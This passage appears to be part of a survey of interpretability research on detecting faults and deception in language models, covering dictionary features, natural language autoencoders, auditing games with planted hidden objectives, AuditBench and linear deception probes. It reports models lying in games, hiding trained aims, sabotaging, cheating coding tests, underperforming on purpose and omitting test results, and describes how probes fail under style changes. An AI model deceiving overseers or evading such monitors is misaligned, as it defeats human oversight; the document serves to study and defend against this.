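Other faults are so visible in the outputs that features have little to add. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to rewards used in training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response of all other responses combined. Counting the word and sorting the responses by personality would have been enough to show where to look next. OpenAI switched off the personality and removed the faulty reward.

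In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, to a maths problem even though its written working kept arriving at 24. Before using an NLA to investigate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

### The searches nobody publishes

A collection of case reports can't show how often the method works. Suppose a team investigates 40 faults, finds a clear cause for ten and writes up the best three. Readers will see only the three successes. Lindsey and colleagues report a success rate of about a quarter and call their published cases a biased sample, but most reports give no such figure. Many reports also come from companies studying their own models with their own training data, so outsiders can't repeat the search or count the failed attempts.

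Selection also happens within a single case. If 1% of irrelevant features passed a steering test by chance, a team that screened 1,000 of them would keep ten. Wang and colleagues also kept ten of 1,000, but chance doesn't explain their result well, because their features worked in both directions and across several misaligned models, and Vetter and colleagues found similar features in other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) requires a comparison with random directions in its own persona experiments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared their features with random ones, and many of their features had effects outside the usual range for random ones.

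A fairer test is to give several methods the same fault and report every result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the model that scored its replies. Those researchers had taught it about the errors by adding documents about a fictional study to its pretraining text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents different sets of tools and asked them to find the root cause.

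Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the fictional study almost immediately, and an NLA did not help them. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they spent most of their time on that data, and an NLA helped them. Agents with an NLA could still succeed without access to any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these settings. They revealed features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

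## Controlled tests: deception features against staged lies and planted secrets

Investigators of a real fault can rarely be sure they have found the whole explanation, because there is no known answer to check it against. Experimenters avoid this problem by staging a lie or training a secret into a model, then checking whether a tool finds it. Many of these tests use dictionary features.

### Deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

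The features for lying and deception that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 belong to a larger group related to secrecy, manipulation and power. The text that activated them most strongly was largely about people and companies.

| Feature | Examples of text that activated it |
|---|---|
| Treacherous turns | A company that switches the terms after a takeover; a platform that adds advertising once it dominates |
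| Biding time and hiding strength | Someone waiting years for revenge; an army too weak to fight yet |
| Influence and manipulation | Advice on staying on a boss's radar |
| Secrecy | Covert operations; a pseudonymous gift to a synagogue |

A monitor built on the secrecy feature might therefore raise an alarm when a user asks how to give money anonymously. Harmless questions about the model itself could also cause false alarms. When the researchers asked Claude such questions, features for destructive AI and entrapment became active. They point out that a model may use a feature for harmful AI just to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

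To find features like these, the researchers ran a few prompts on a topic and kept the features that were active on all of them. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. They needed no labelled lies to train the dictionary, but this search is more likely to find features for text about deception than features that are active when the model deceives someone.

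Steering gave more direct evidence. With the secrecy feature clamped to five times its highest normal activation, Claude planned a lie to the user in a scratchpad meant for thinking aloud. But strong steering can produce behaviour that the model normally resists. With a feature for hatred and slurs clamped to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. Templeton and colleagues caution that this output doesn't show what the model would say in normal operation.

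The researchers also tried to correct an untruth that Claude told without any steering. They asked it to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

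This example comes closer to detecting deception than the scratchpad experiment does, but it is a single prompt. It also doesn't show that Claude represented its claim as false, so Claude may have been playing along or wrong about its own abilities. The researchers noticed a feature for inner conflict, which someone watching only the features with "deception" in their labels could have missed.

Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and these results fit that warning. The features show that Claude 3 Sonnet represents lies, and the steering shows that researchers can make it plan one, but neither shows how often it lies on its own. Templeton and colleagues also said they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

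### A game that rewards lying

A fairer test of a deception feature is to give a model a reason to lie, wait until it does, and see whether the feature becomes active. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a scenario based on the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. The model receives an invented record of a game that has reached round six. It is the hidden leader of the Fascists, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks them. The model will probably lose if it admits its role but may win if it claims to be a Liberal.

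All 38 models tested lied at least once, but this doesn't show that they lied often. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and a model that lied only 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. The lying did not depend on the political theme, since all six models tested on a version with Snails and Slugs also lied at least once.

The researchers then looked at public dictionaries whose features had been labelled automatically. In Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

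Steering also failed to stop the model from lying. Using Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, the team tried more than 100 features related to deception, turning them down as far as the controls allowed and in some cases up. The model, secretly the leader of the Slugs, still claimed to be a Snail. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the method worked.

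The game may not be a good test of features for deceiving a user. The prompt gives the model its role, so the model's statement contradicts information it has. But bluffing is part of the game, and the user who supplied the record already knows the answer. The model is in much the same position as the assistant that plays a dishonest contractor in a story. A feature that represented an intention to mislead the user could therefore be inactive here without being faulty. Inactivity is harder to explain for features labelled "deception and manipulation", since the whole scene is about deceiving the other players.

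### Trades that the features could separate

The same paper also reports a more encouraging result. The researchers wrote 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade shares on inside information, and sorted the replies of a compressed version of Llama 70B into three groups. In "engagement" replies the model made the trade, in "helpful" replies it found the trade but didn't carry it out, and all other replies counted as "refusal". The researchers compared average feature activations between engagement and refusal in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using a separate dictionary of about 65,000 features for each. The larger model's features had no labels. In plots that place similar activation patterns near each other, engagement and refusal formed separate clusters for both models.

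DeLeeuw and colleagues describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The 8B dictionary had labels, and the features that differed most were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. One would expect these features to distinguish a trade order from a refusal whether or not the model was being dishonest. The replies also seem to have come only from the 70B model. If so, the 8B model had made no decision of its own, and the separation in its features must reflect differences in the text.

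The paper also does not report accuracy on new prompts. With 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance.

Named features can still fail where a large set of unnamed ones succeeds. Suppose that ten independent, normally distributed features are each half a standard deviation more active, on average, on dishonest answers than on honest ones. Any one of them ranks a random dishonest answer above a random honest one only 64% of the time, too weak a signal for anyone to call it a deception feature. Their sum does so 87% of the time. Steering one of the ten would also change little, because the other nine would be unaffected.

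Automatic labels can also mislead. A feature labelled "deception" may represent betrayal in novels, and the label on a feature that helps the model maintain a false claim may not mention deception at all. Both results are preliminary and show at most that searching a public feature dictionary for the word "deception" is a poor way to detect lies. Testing whether combinations of features detect real lies better than simple probes would require labelled examples.

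### A model trained to hide its aim

A lie in a game lasts for one reply, but a model could also have a lasting aim that it never mentions. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find such an aim. The model was the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku on which researchers later tried natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Its hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, which rate replies during training, by exploiting their errors.

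Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this aim. Its pretraining text included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and some were harmful, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while hiding that it was doing so. The remaining five tested whether it had learned the general aim or only 47 separate habits. The invented reward models also gave very low scores to replies that admitted to flaws caused by training, so keeping the secret also served the aim.

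Four teams investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three found its hidden aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026), a later study of auditing tools.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to dictionary features. The dictionary in the original audit had also been trained on the fictional documents, so it could have learned a feature for the secret directly from them. Some text-only methods also revealed information. One asks the model to continue a third-person sentence about the assistant instead of replying as the assistant, and 11.4% of the results mentioned reward-model biases. At that rate, 20 attempts would produce at least one mention about 91% of the time. Having the model write the user's next message worked in only 1.2% of samples.

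Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the test with AI agents in place of people, since an agent can retake the test without remembering the answer. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic thought that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success. However, it had used the same test while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

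Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents in that work could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the fictional documents. They worry that a dictionary may therefore be little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. A developer can train the dictionary on all of the model's training data, but that won't help if the model's aim arose without any document describing it.

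Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, offer some evidence that an ordinary dictionary can still be useful. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to pursue the same aim, and the resulting model also exploited the preferences left out of its later training. Once this model had been trained to resist questioning, the text-only methods that had worked on the original almost never worked on it. The researchers then used a public dictionary trained without the fictional documents to examine the 20 features most active at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

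One of them, feature 30277, was active exactly where the model was exploiting a preference. It responded when the model added a country's population in brackets, used pointless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits have nothing obvious in common except the hidden aim. The feature was also active on the fictional documents. But in the original Llama, it had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and to some text about machine learning.

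An auditor relying on the old label would probably have skipped this feature. The researchers recognised the pattern because they already had the list of preferences, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have led an auditing team to the aim. *When are concealment features learned* extends the search on the same model and describes 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment, including some for an appreciative deflection and a boilerplate self-description. Features like these seem to match what a model does when it avoids a question more closely than a feature for betrayal would.

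### What an NLA adds, and where its knowledge comes from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the dictionary's advantage by training both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. Agents with the NLA could then find the root cause without any training data, but the autoencoder did not reliably help them.

To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and read that this was an example of known reward-model biases. The NLA helped agents connect the model's odd habits, but it did not help them find significantly more of them. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two of the researchers had adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. The results are not comparable with the earlier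 13% and 42%, because the agents were different and the new instructions gave more credit for evidence from inside the model than the 2025 grading had.

The NLA had its own advantage, because the half that writes the explanations started as a copy of the model under study and so already contained the secret. Given an activation vector about chocolate in a recipe, it could have supplied the connection to reward models from its own weights. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the secret, and the researchers themselves interpret the result as drawing out what the model had learned. But it weakens the evidence that the model was representing its aim when it wrote the recipe. Testing an NLA that started from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help show whether the connection came from the activation or from the NLA's own weights.

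The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often produced text about particular biases but not about the idea of a reward model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

A good reconstruction does not show that an NLA's explanation is true, either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the NLA's initial training used only implausible statements. This NLA rebuilt activation vectors nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Agents therefore need to test an NLA's explanations by other means, such as asking the model further questions.

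### Fourteen secrets and thirteen sets of tools

Testing tools on one model with one hidden aim can't show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* has 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, opposing AI regulation, and passing coding tests by writing in the expected answers. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either 3,000 example conversations (mixed with ordinary ones) or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

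Concealment training was necessary because many of the models confessed without it. In their summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger of the two concealment methods, which penalised confessions directly, reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. The weaker method only gave examples of replies that did not confess.

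The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so each overall rate below comes from 896 runs.

| What the agent had besides chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
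|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked with text alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, the five tools that examine model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, these tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on those trained on conversations.

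Honesty steering did the most harm because steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. The honesty feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had produced a true answer about the forgotten word, but the researchers could check that answer because they already knew the word. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell whether a confession is true.

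Dictionary features did help in one case that the researchers highlight. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and returned active features grouped by theme, including AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until the model revealed its bias. But two of the text-only tools with helpers succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

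In other cases the features provided useful clues, but the agent didn't follow them up. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the secret, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent or a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence. The scores therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and a low score doesn't prove that the features lacked the information.

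### Planted secrets and real ones

These audits test whether a tool can find a planted secret. A secret that arises in ordinary training might be harder to find, because that training could spread an aim over many features. Fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour, by contrast, changes a small part of a model in a way that is fairly easy to read. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that the changes to the weights are concentrated enough that keeping only their dominant direction isolates the planted behaviour.

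Training on documents also gives the model a description of its own secret that it can repeat. This probably explains much of the success of text completion in *AuditBench*, since continuing raw text is close to how those models learned the behaviour. With a helper, text completion found the secret in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment method, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If real secrets resemble those in the models trained on conversations, the high scores for text-only tools may not carry over any better than the modest gains from tools that examine the model's internals.

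On the other hand, an accidental aim might be easier to draw out in conversation, because developers don't normally train a model to resist questions about one specific behaviour, as these researchers did. But a model that learned to deceive because deception earned rewards would also have learned to conceal what its testers were looking for, which could make it harder to catch than any of the 56. Nobody knows which kind of planted secret is the best stand-in, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds. They also cite an audit of models that deliberately underperformed, in which access to text alone was not enough to identify them.

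*AuditBench* also has no innocent models, since all 56 have a secret, and the agent is not penalized for its nine wrong guesses. The success rates therefore provide little information about false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test in which a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

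## Probe benchmarks: detecting deception from labelled examples

Each audit produces a single verdict, so measuring how often audits raise false alarms requires many harmless models. A detector that scores individual replies is easier to test, because one model can write thousands of replies. The most common such detector is a deception probe, a linear classifier trained on activation vectors from examples labelled honest or deceptive.

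### How to build a deception probe

The obvious training set would be a list of true and false statements. But a probe trained on it might learn to recognise falsehood, which includes honest mistakes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, instead used pairs of examples with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on this method and describe the steps:

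1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Feed it to the model twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the text stops at a point like "The blue whale is the" and is not yet true or false.
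4. Save the activation vector at each remaining token in one layer of the residual stream.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from a vector which instruction the model received.

The words are the same in both versions, so the probe can't succeed by recognising particular words in the reply. Logistic regression gives each vector x a score s, then turns the score into a probability p that the instruction was deceptive:

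s = w·x + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Here w is a learned direction in activation space and b is a learned offset. The loss is −ln p on a deceptive example and −ln(1 − p) on an honest one. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss, and a penalty on the length of w makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in a small training set.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and training has arrived at w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with the vector (1, 2), from an honest example, gets a score of 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 0.31. A token with the vector (2, 1), from a deceptive example, gets a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

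To judge a new reply, researchers average the probe's scores for its tokens and compare the average with a threshold. They set the threshold at the score that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceed. The false-alarm rate is therefore 1% for ordinary chat, though it may be higher for other kinds of text.

### High scores in unfamiliar settings

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama 3.3 70B in situations very different from the training data, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They measured its performance with the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on unrelated chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive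 replies.

The probe works to some extent on a model hiding a trade, even though it was trained on such simple examples, but the researchers concluded that its performance was insufficient as a robust defence. Apollo Research's summary of its study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), reports that the probe was much less active on ordinary replies unrelated to deception. The probe may therefore partly detect text about deception, rather than deception itself. An honest reply about fraud could then score higher than an honest reply about cooking, so a threshold set on replies about cooking would be too low for a bank's chatbot and could flag its honest replies about fraud.

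Apollo Research also lists some common errors. The probe flagged replies in which the model confessed to an earlier deception. On some other replies, its scores for individual tokens were sensible but their average was misleading. For example, if a 200-token reply contains a ten-token lie, and the probe scores the lie's tokens 4 and the others −1, the average is only −0.75. At least one false alarm, on a plainly honest reply, had no obvious explanation.

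The researchers also tried other probes, and no single variant was best at everything. One, trained on role-play in which characters had a reason to lie, separated deceptive replies from honest ones in the same scenario but couldn't separate them from ordinary chat. For another, the researchers appended a question asking whether the last reply was deceptive, followed by the answer "No", and read the activations on that added text. This probe separated deceptive replies from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

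Apollo Research also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, even though the team had spent more effort refining the probes. So these tests don't show that looking inside the model reveals more than reading what it wrote. A probe would be most valuable when the transcript looks innocent, and the team names such cases as the next thing to test.

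### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones is less useful when deception is rare. If a model writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive, the monitor would flag about 95 deceptive replies and 999 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
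| All replies | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct. An operator who blocked every flagged reply would block more than ten honest replies for each deceptive one. For half of the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Checking a rate that low takes many thousands of ordinary replies, because a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one false alarm.

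The probe could still save a lot of work. Someone who read only the flagged replies would read about 1% of the total and find 95% of the deception. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the flagged replies, about 90% of those it flagged again would be deceptive. The 90% figure holds only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and two probes that both respond to text about fraud would tend to make the same mistakes.

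The 95% figure may also be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the 2025 work at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the published results only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, when it should have used each reply's average score. Long replies dominate the pool. If 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, and the other two have five tokens each and high scores, those two supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens and hardly affect the threshold. The threshold can then be low enough to flag both, which is a false alarm rate of 2%.

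When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, the catch rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. In the example above, that would lower the share of flags that are correct only from about 9% to 7%, because most flags are false alarms either way. But the monitor would miss 27 deceptive replies instead of 5. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't use a threshold.

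### Probes compared with dictionary features

In the previous tests, automatically labelled deception features were often inactive when a model lied. Labelled examples allow a fairer comparison because researchers can use them to choose and combine the best features in a dictionary, regardless of how those features were labelled. Apollo Research did this by training one of its probes on the activations of dictionary features instead of the raw activation vectors. This probe did consistently, though only somewhat, worse than the version trained on raw vectors.

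*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested both approaches on a text version of the game of that name. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks while two impostors secretly kill them, and the players periodically vote on whom to eject. The researchers gave the models only the rules, and the impostors deceived the others without being told to. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded each output for lying and for deception. A probe trained on a general set of honest and dishonest examples, with no data from the game, had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

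They took the dictionary features whose activations differed most between honest and dishonest answers to a set of factual questions, and tested how well each one separated impostors from crewmates. These are some of the results.

| Subject of the feature, according to its label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant promoting honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation and fraud | 0.675 |
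| The assistant being open about its limitations | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception and lying | 0.182 |

The best feature did nearly as well as the probe, but its label was about honesty. The last feature tended to rank the players backwards, possibly because it responds more to talk about deception than to deception itself. Reversing its scores would give a respectable 0.818, but you would need labelled examples to know to reverse them. Steering with the top features didn't make impostors lie less. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model hallucinate.

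The comparison has some flaws. The probe ran on Microsoft's Phi-4, while the features seem to come from a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also point out that deception in the game is closely tied to being an impostor. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the player's role, which the prompt states.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more careful comparison, though on a different problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, adding some jailbreaks to the harmful ones, then tested the detectors on requests from other sources with new jailbreaks. The test also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

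They found that an ordinary linear probe did better on the new data than dictionary features, the opposite of what they had expected. A probe can use any direction in activation space, including ones that match the labels by coincidence, and a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less able to do so. The probe nevertheless had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new data. A single dictionary feature couldn't properly separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse when the kind of prompt changed. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

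One reason is that the dictionary had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, its AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar data but by 0.04–0.05 on the new data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a more basic problem. In a synthetic test with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

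The DeepMind team said it deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders because of this experiment and other disappointing results. The experiment tested for harmful intent rather than deception, and harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a few features to capture. But the result agrees with Apollo Research's on deception itself, so a linear probe seems the better choice for a property that someone can already label, and it also needs less compute.

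### Are dictionaries for discovery?

Defenders of dictionaries reply that this was the wrong way to test them. In a discussion below the DeepMind post, Samuel Marks, who led the audit of the model with a hidden aim, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a better classifier than a linear probe. The experiment tests whether classifiers work better on new data when they use only a few meaningful concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is. A dictionary can also help researchers notice something nobody had thought to label, whereas they have to decide in advance what a probe should look for.

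A member of the DeepMind team agreed that sparse autoencoders were most interesting for discovery and generating hypotheses, but replied that a tool justified on practical grounds should also work on tasks people care about. The team's own experience supports using them for discovery. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar flaws before training anything, so the sparse autoencoder helped improve the data for the linear probe that later outperformed it.

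Dictionaries may not be necessary even for detecting misleading patterns and poor data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could do this about as well. For instance, researchers can read the passages to which a linear probe gives the highest scores.

Marks thought that discovery accounted for only about a third of the value of interpretability. He put more weight on cases where no labelled data can separate the behaviour people want from the behaviour they fear. For example, a model might tell users what it believes is correct, or what it expects them to believe is correct. As long as the users are right, both behaviours produce the same answers, so labelled answers can't distinguish them. Another participant doubted that this would matter in practice, because developers could put the same effort into creating better data.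 For deception, Marks's worry seems reasonable, since nobody has a large collection of confirmed lies that a capable model told for its own reasons. The audits in the previous section gave little evidence that dictionaries can fill that gap.

### Does the probe detect the lie or the instruction?

The training pairs differ only in their instructions, so a probe may learn to detect whether the model was told to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found strong evidence of this in Google's Gemma 3 models. Kumar asked the models factual questions, with instructions to answer either honestly or falsely. When told to answer falsely, the models still gave the correct answer in 29–41% of cases. The probe separated these correct answers from replies given under honest instructions just as well as it separated actual lies, with an AUROC of about 0.999 in both cases. If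 it were detecting lies, it should have given the correct answers lower scores.

One could still say that the model intended to deceive and failed. Natarajan and colleagues favour a similar interpretation. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and method of choosing tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%, so they conclude that probes detect deceptive intent. However, a probe that simply recognised the effects of certain instructions would produce the same pattern. The difference matters for a monitor because a model that deceived users for its own reasons would have no such instruction in its prompt.

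The game *Among Us* offers some evidence that probes can detect more than instructed deception, since the impostors had no instruction to lie. But the prompt labelled them as impostors, and that word may affect the activations much as an instruction to deceive would.

The same problem complicates a result that otherwise favours probes. Cooney and colleagues prompted models to lie about trivia they knew, then compared a probe with GPT-5.5 Pro reading the transcript. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies, for which guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, the probe scored 0.84 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.53. The activations contained information that wasn't apparent from the text alone. But the researchers had removed the system prompt from the transcript so that GPT-5.5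 Pro couldn't see the instruction to lie, while the probe read activations that the instruction had influenced.

### Different kinds of deception

Kumar also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of deception detects another. The three kinds were false answers to factual questions, deception in role-play, and replies that contradict beliefs the model states elsewhere. In the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, each probe was almost perfect on its own kind. The probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.46 on role-play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, where it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The role-play probe scored 0.774 on factual questions but 0.222 on contradicted beliefs.

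He interprets these failures as evidence against a single direction for deception, and they do support that conclusion. His other argument is weaker. He limited a probe to the one direction along which activations vary most, and its AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also uses only one direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The experiment therefore shows only that the direction along which activations vary most isn't the one that best separates honest from deceptive replies.

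Natarajan and colleagues looked for a better general probe and for specialised ones. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, forgery and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair using Gemma 2 9B. They then compared these probes with the standard probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies.

| Probe | Average AUROC over ten test sets |
|---|---|
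| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The best general probe improved on the standard one by only 0.032, while the specialised probes improved on it by 0.108. The largest gain was on a test in which models are pressured to deny facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a customer who asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for outright lies correctly scored it as honest. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may treat honesty as deceptive when a role calls for lying.

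The gain of 0.108 is optimistic, because the researchers picked the best probe for each test set after seeing the results on it. Even useless probes would differ a little by luck, so the best of 16 would look better than average. To check, they split each set in half and chose the best probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences are partly real. They also built test sets for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16, but it was among the top three on only eight.

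They advise organisations to use a probe that matches the kind of deception that worries them. This is sensible for a company that fears, say, a sales assistant that exaggerates, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a new model is deceptive in a way nobody has anticipated. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the main difficulty is having the right examples in advance.

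Changes in style can also make probes fail. Kumar told the models to answer like a pirate, a robot or a Shakespearean character, among other styles. In the largest model, the standard probe then did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.485. He trained a new probe on plain text and four of the styles, and it averaged 0.983 on four styles it had not seen. He concludes that the original failure came entirely from narrow training data. But he had also moved the probe to a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain text already averaged about 0.92. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the layer, though the added styles also helped.

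### Deception without lying

A model can deceive by saying only true things. The coding assistant in the first section did this when it reported running the tests but left out the result. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso give the example of diverting a discussion to other true statements.

A probe trained to separate true from false statements would miss the deception in such cases even if it worked perfectly, because the assistant's report is true. Truth probes have also had trouble with plain statements. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which an early truth probe misclassified the negations of statements it had been trained on.

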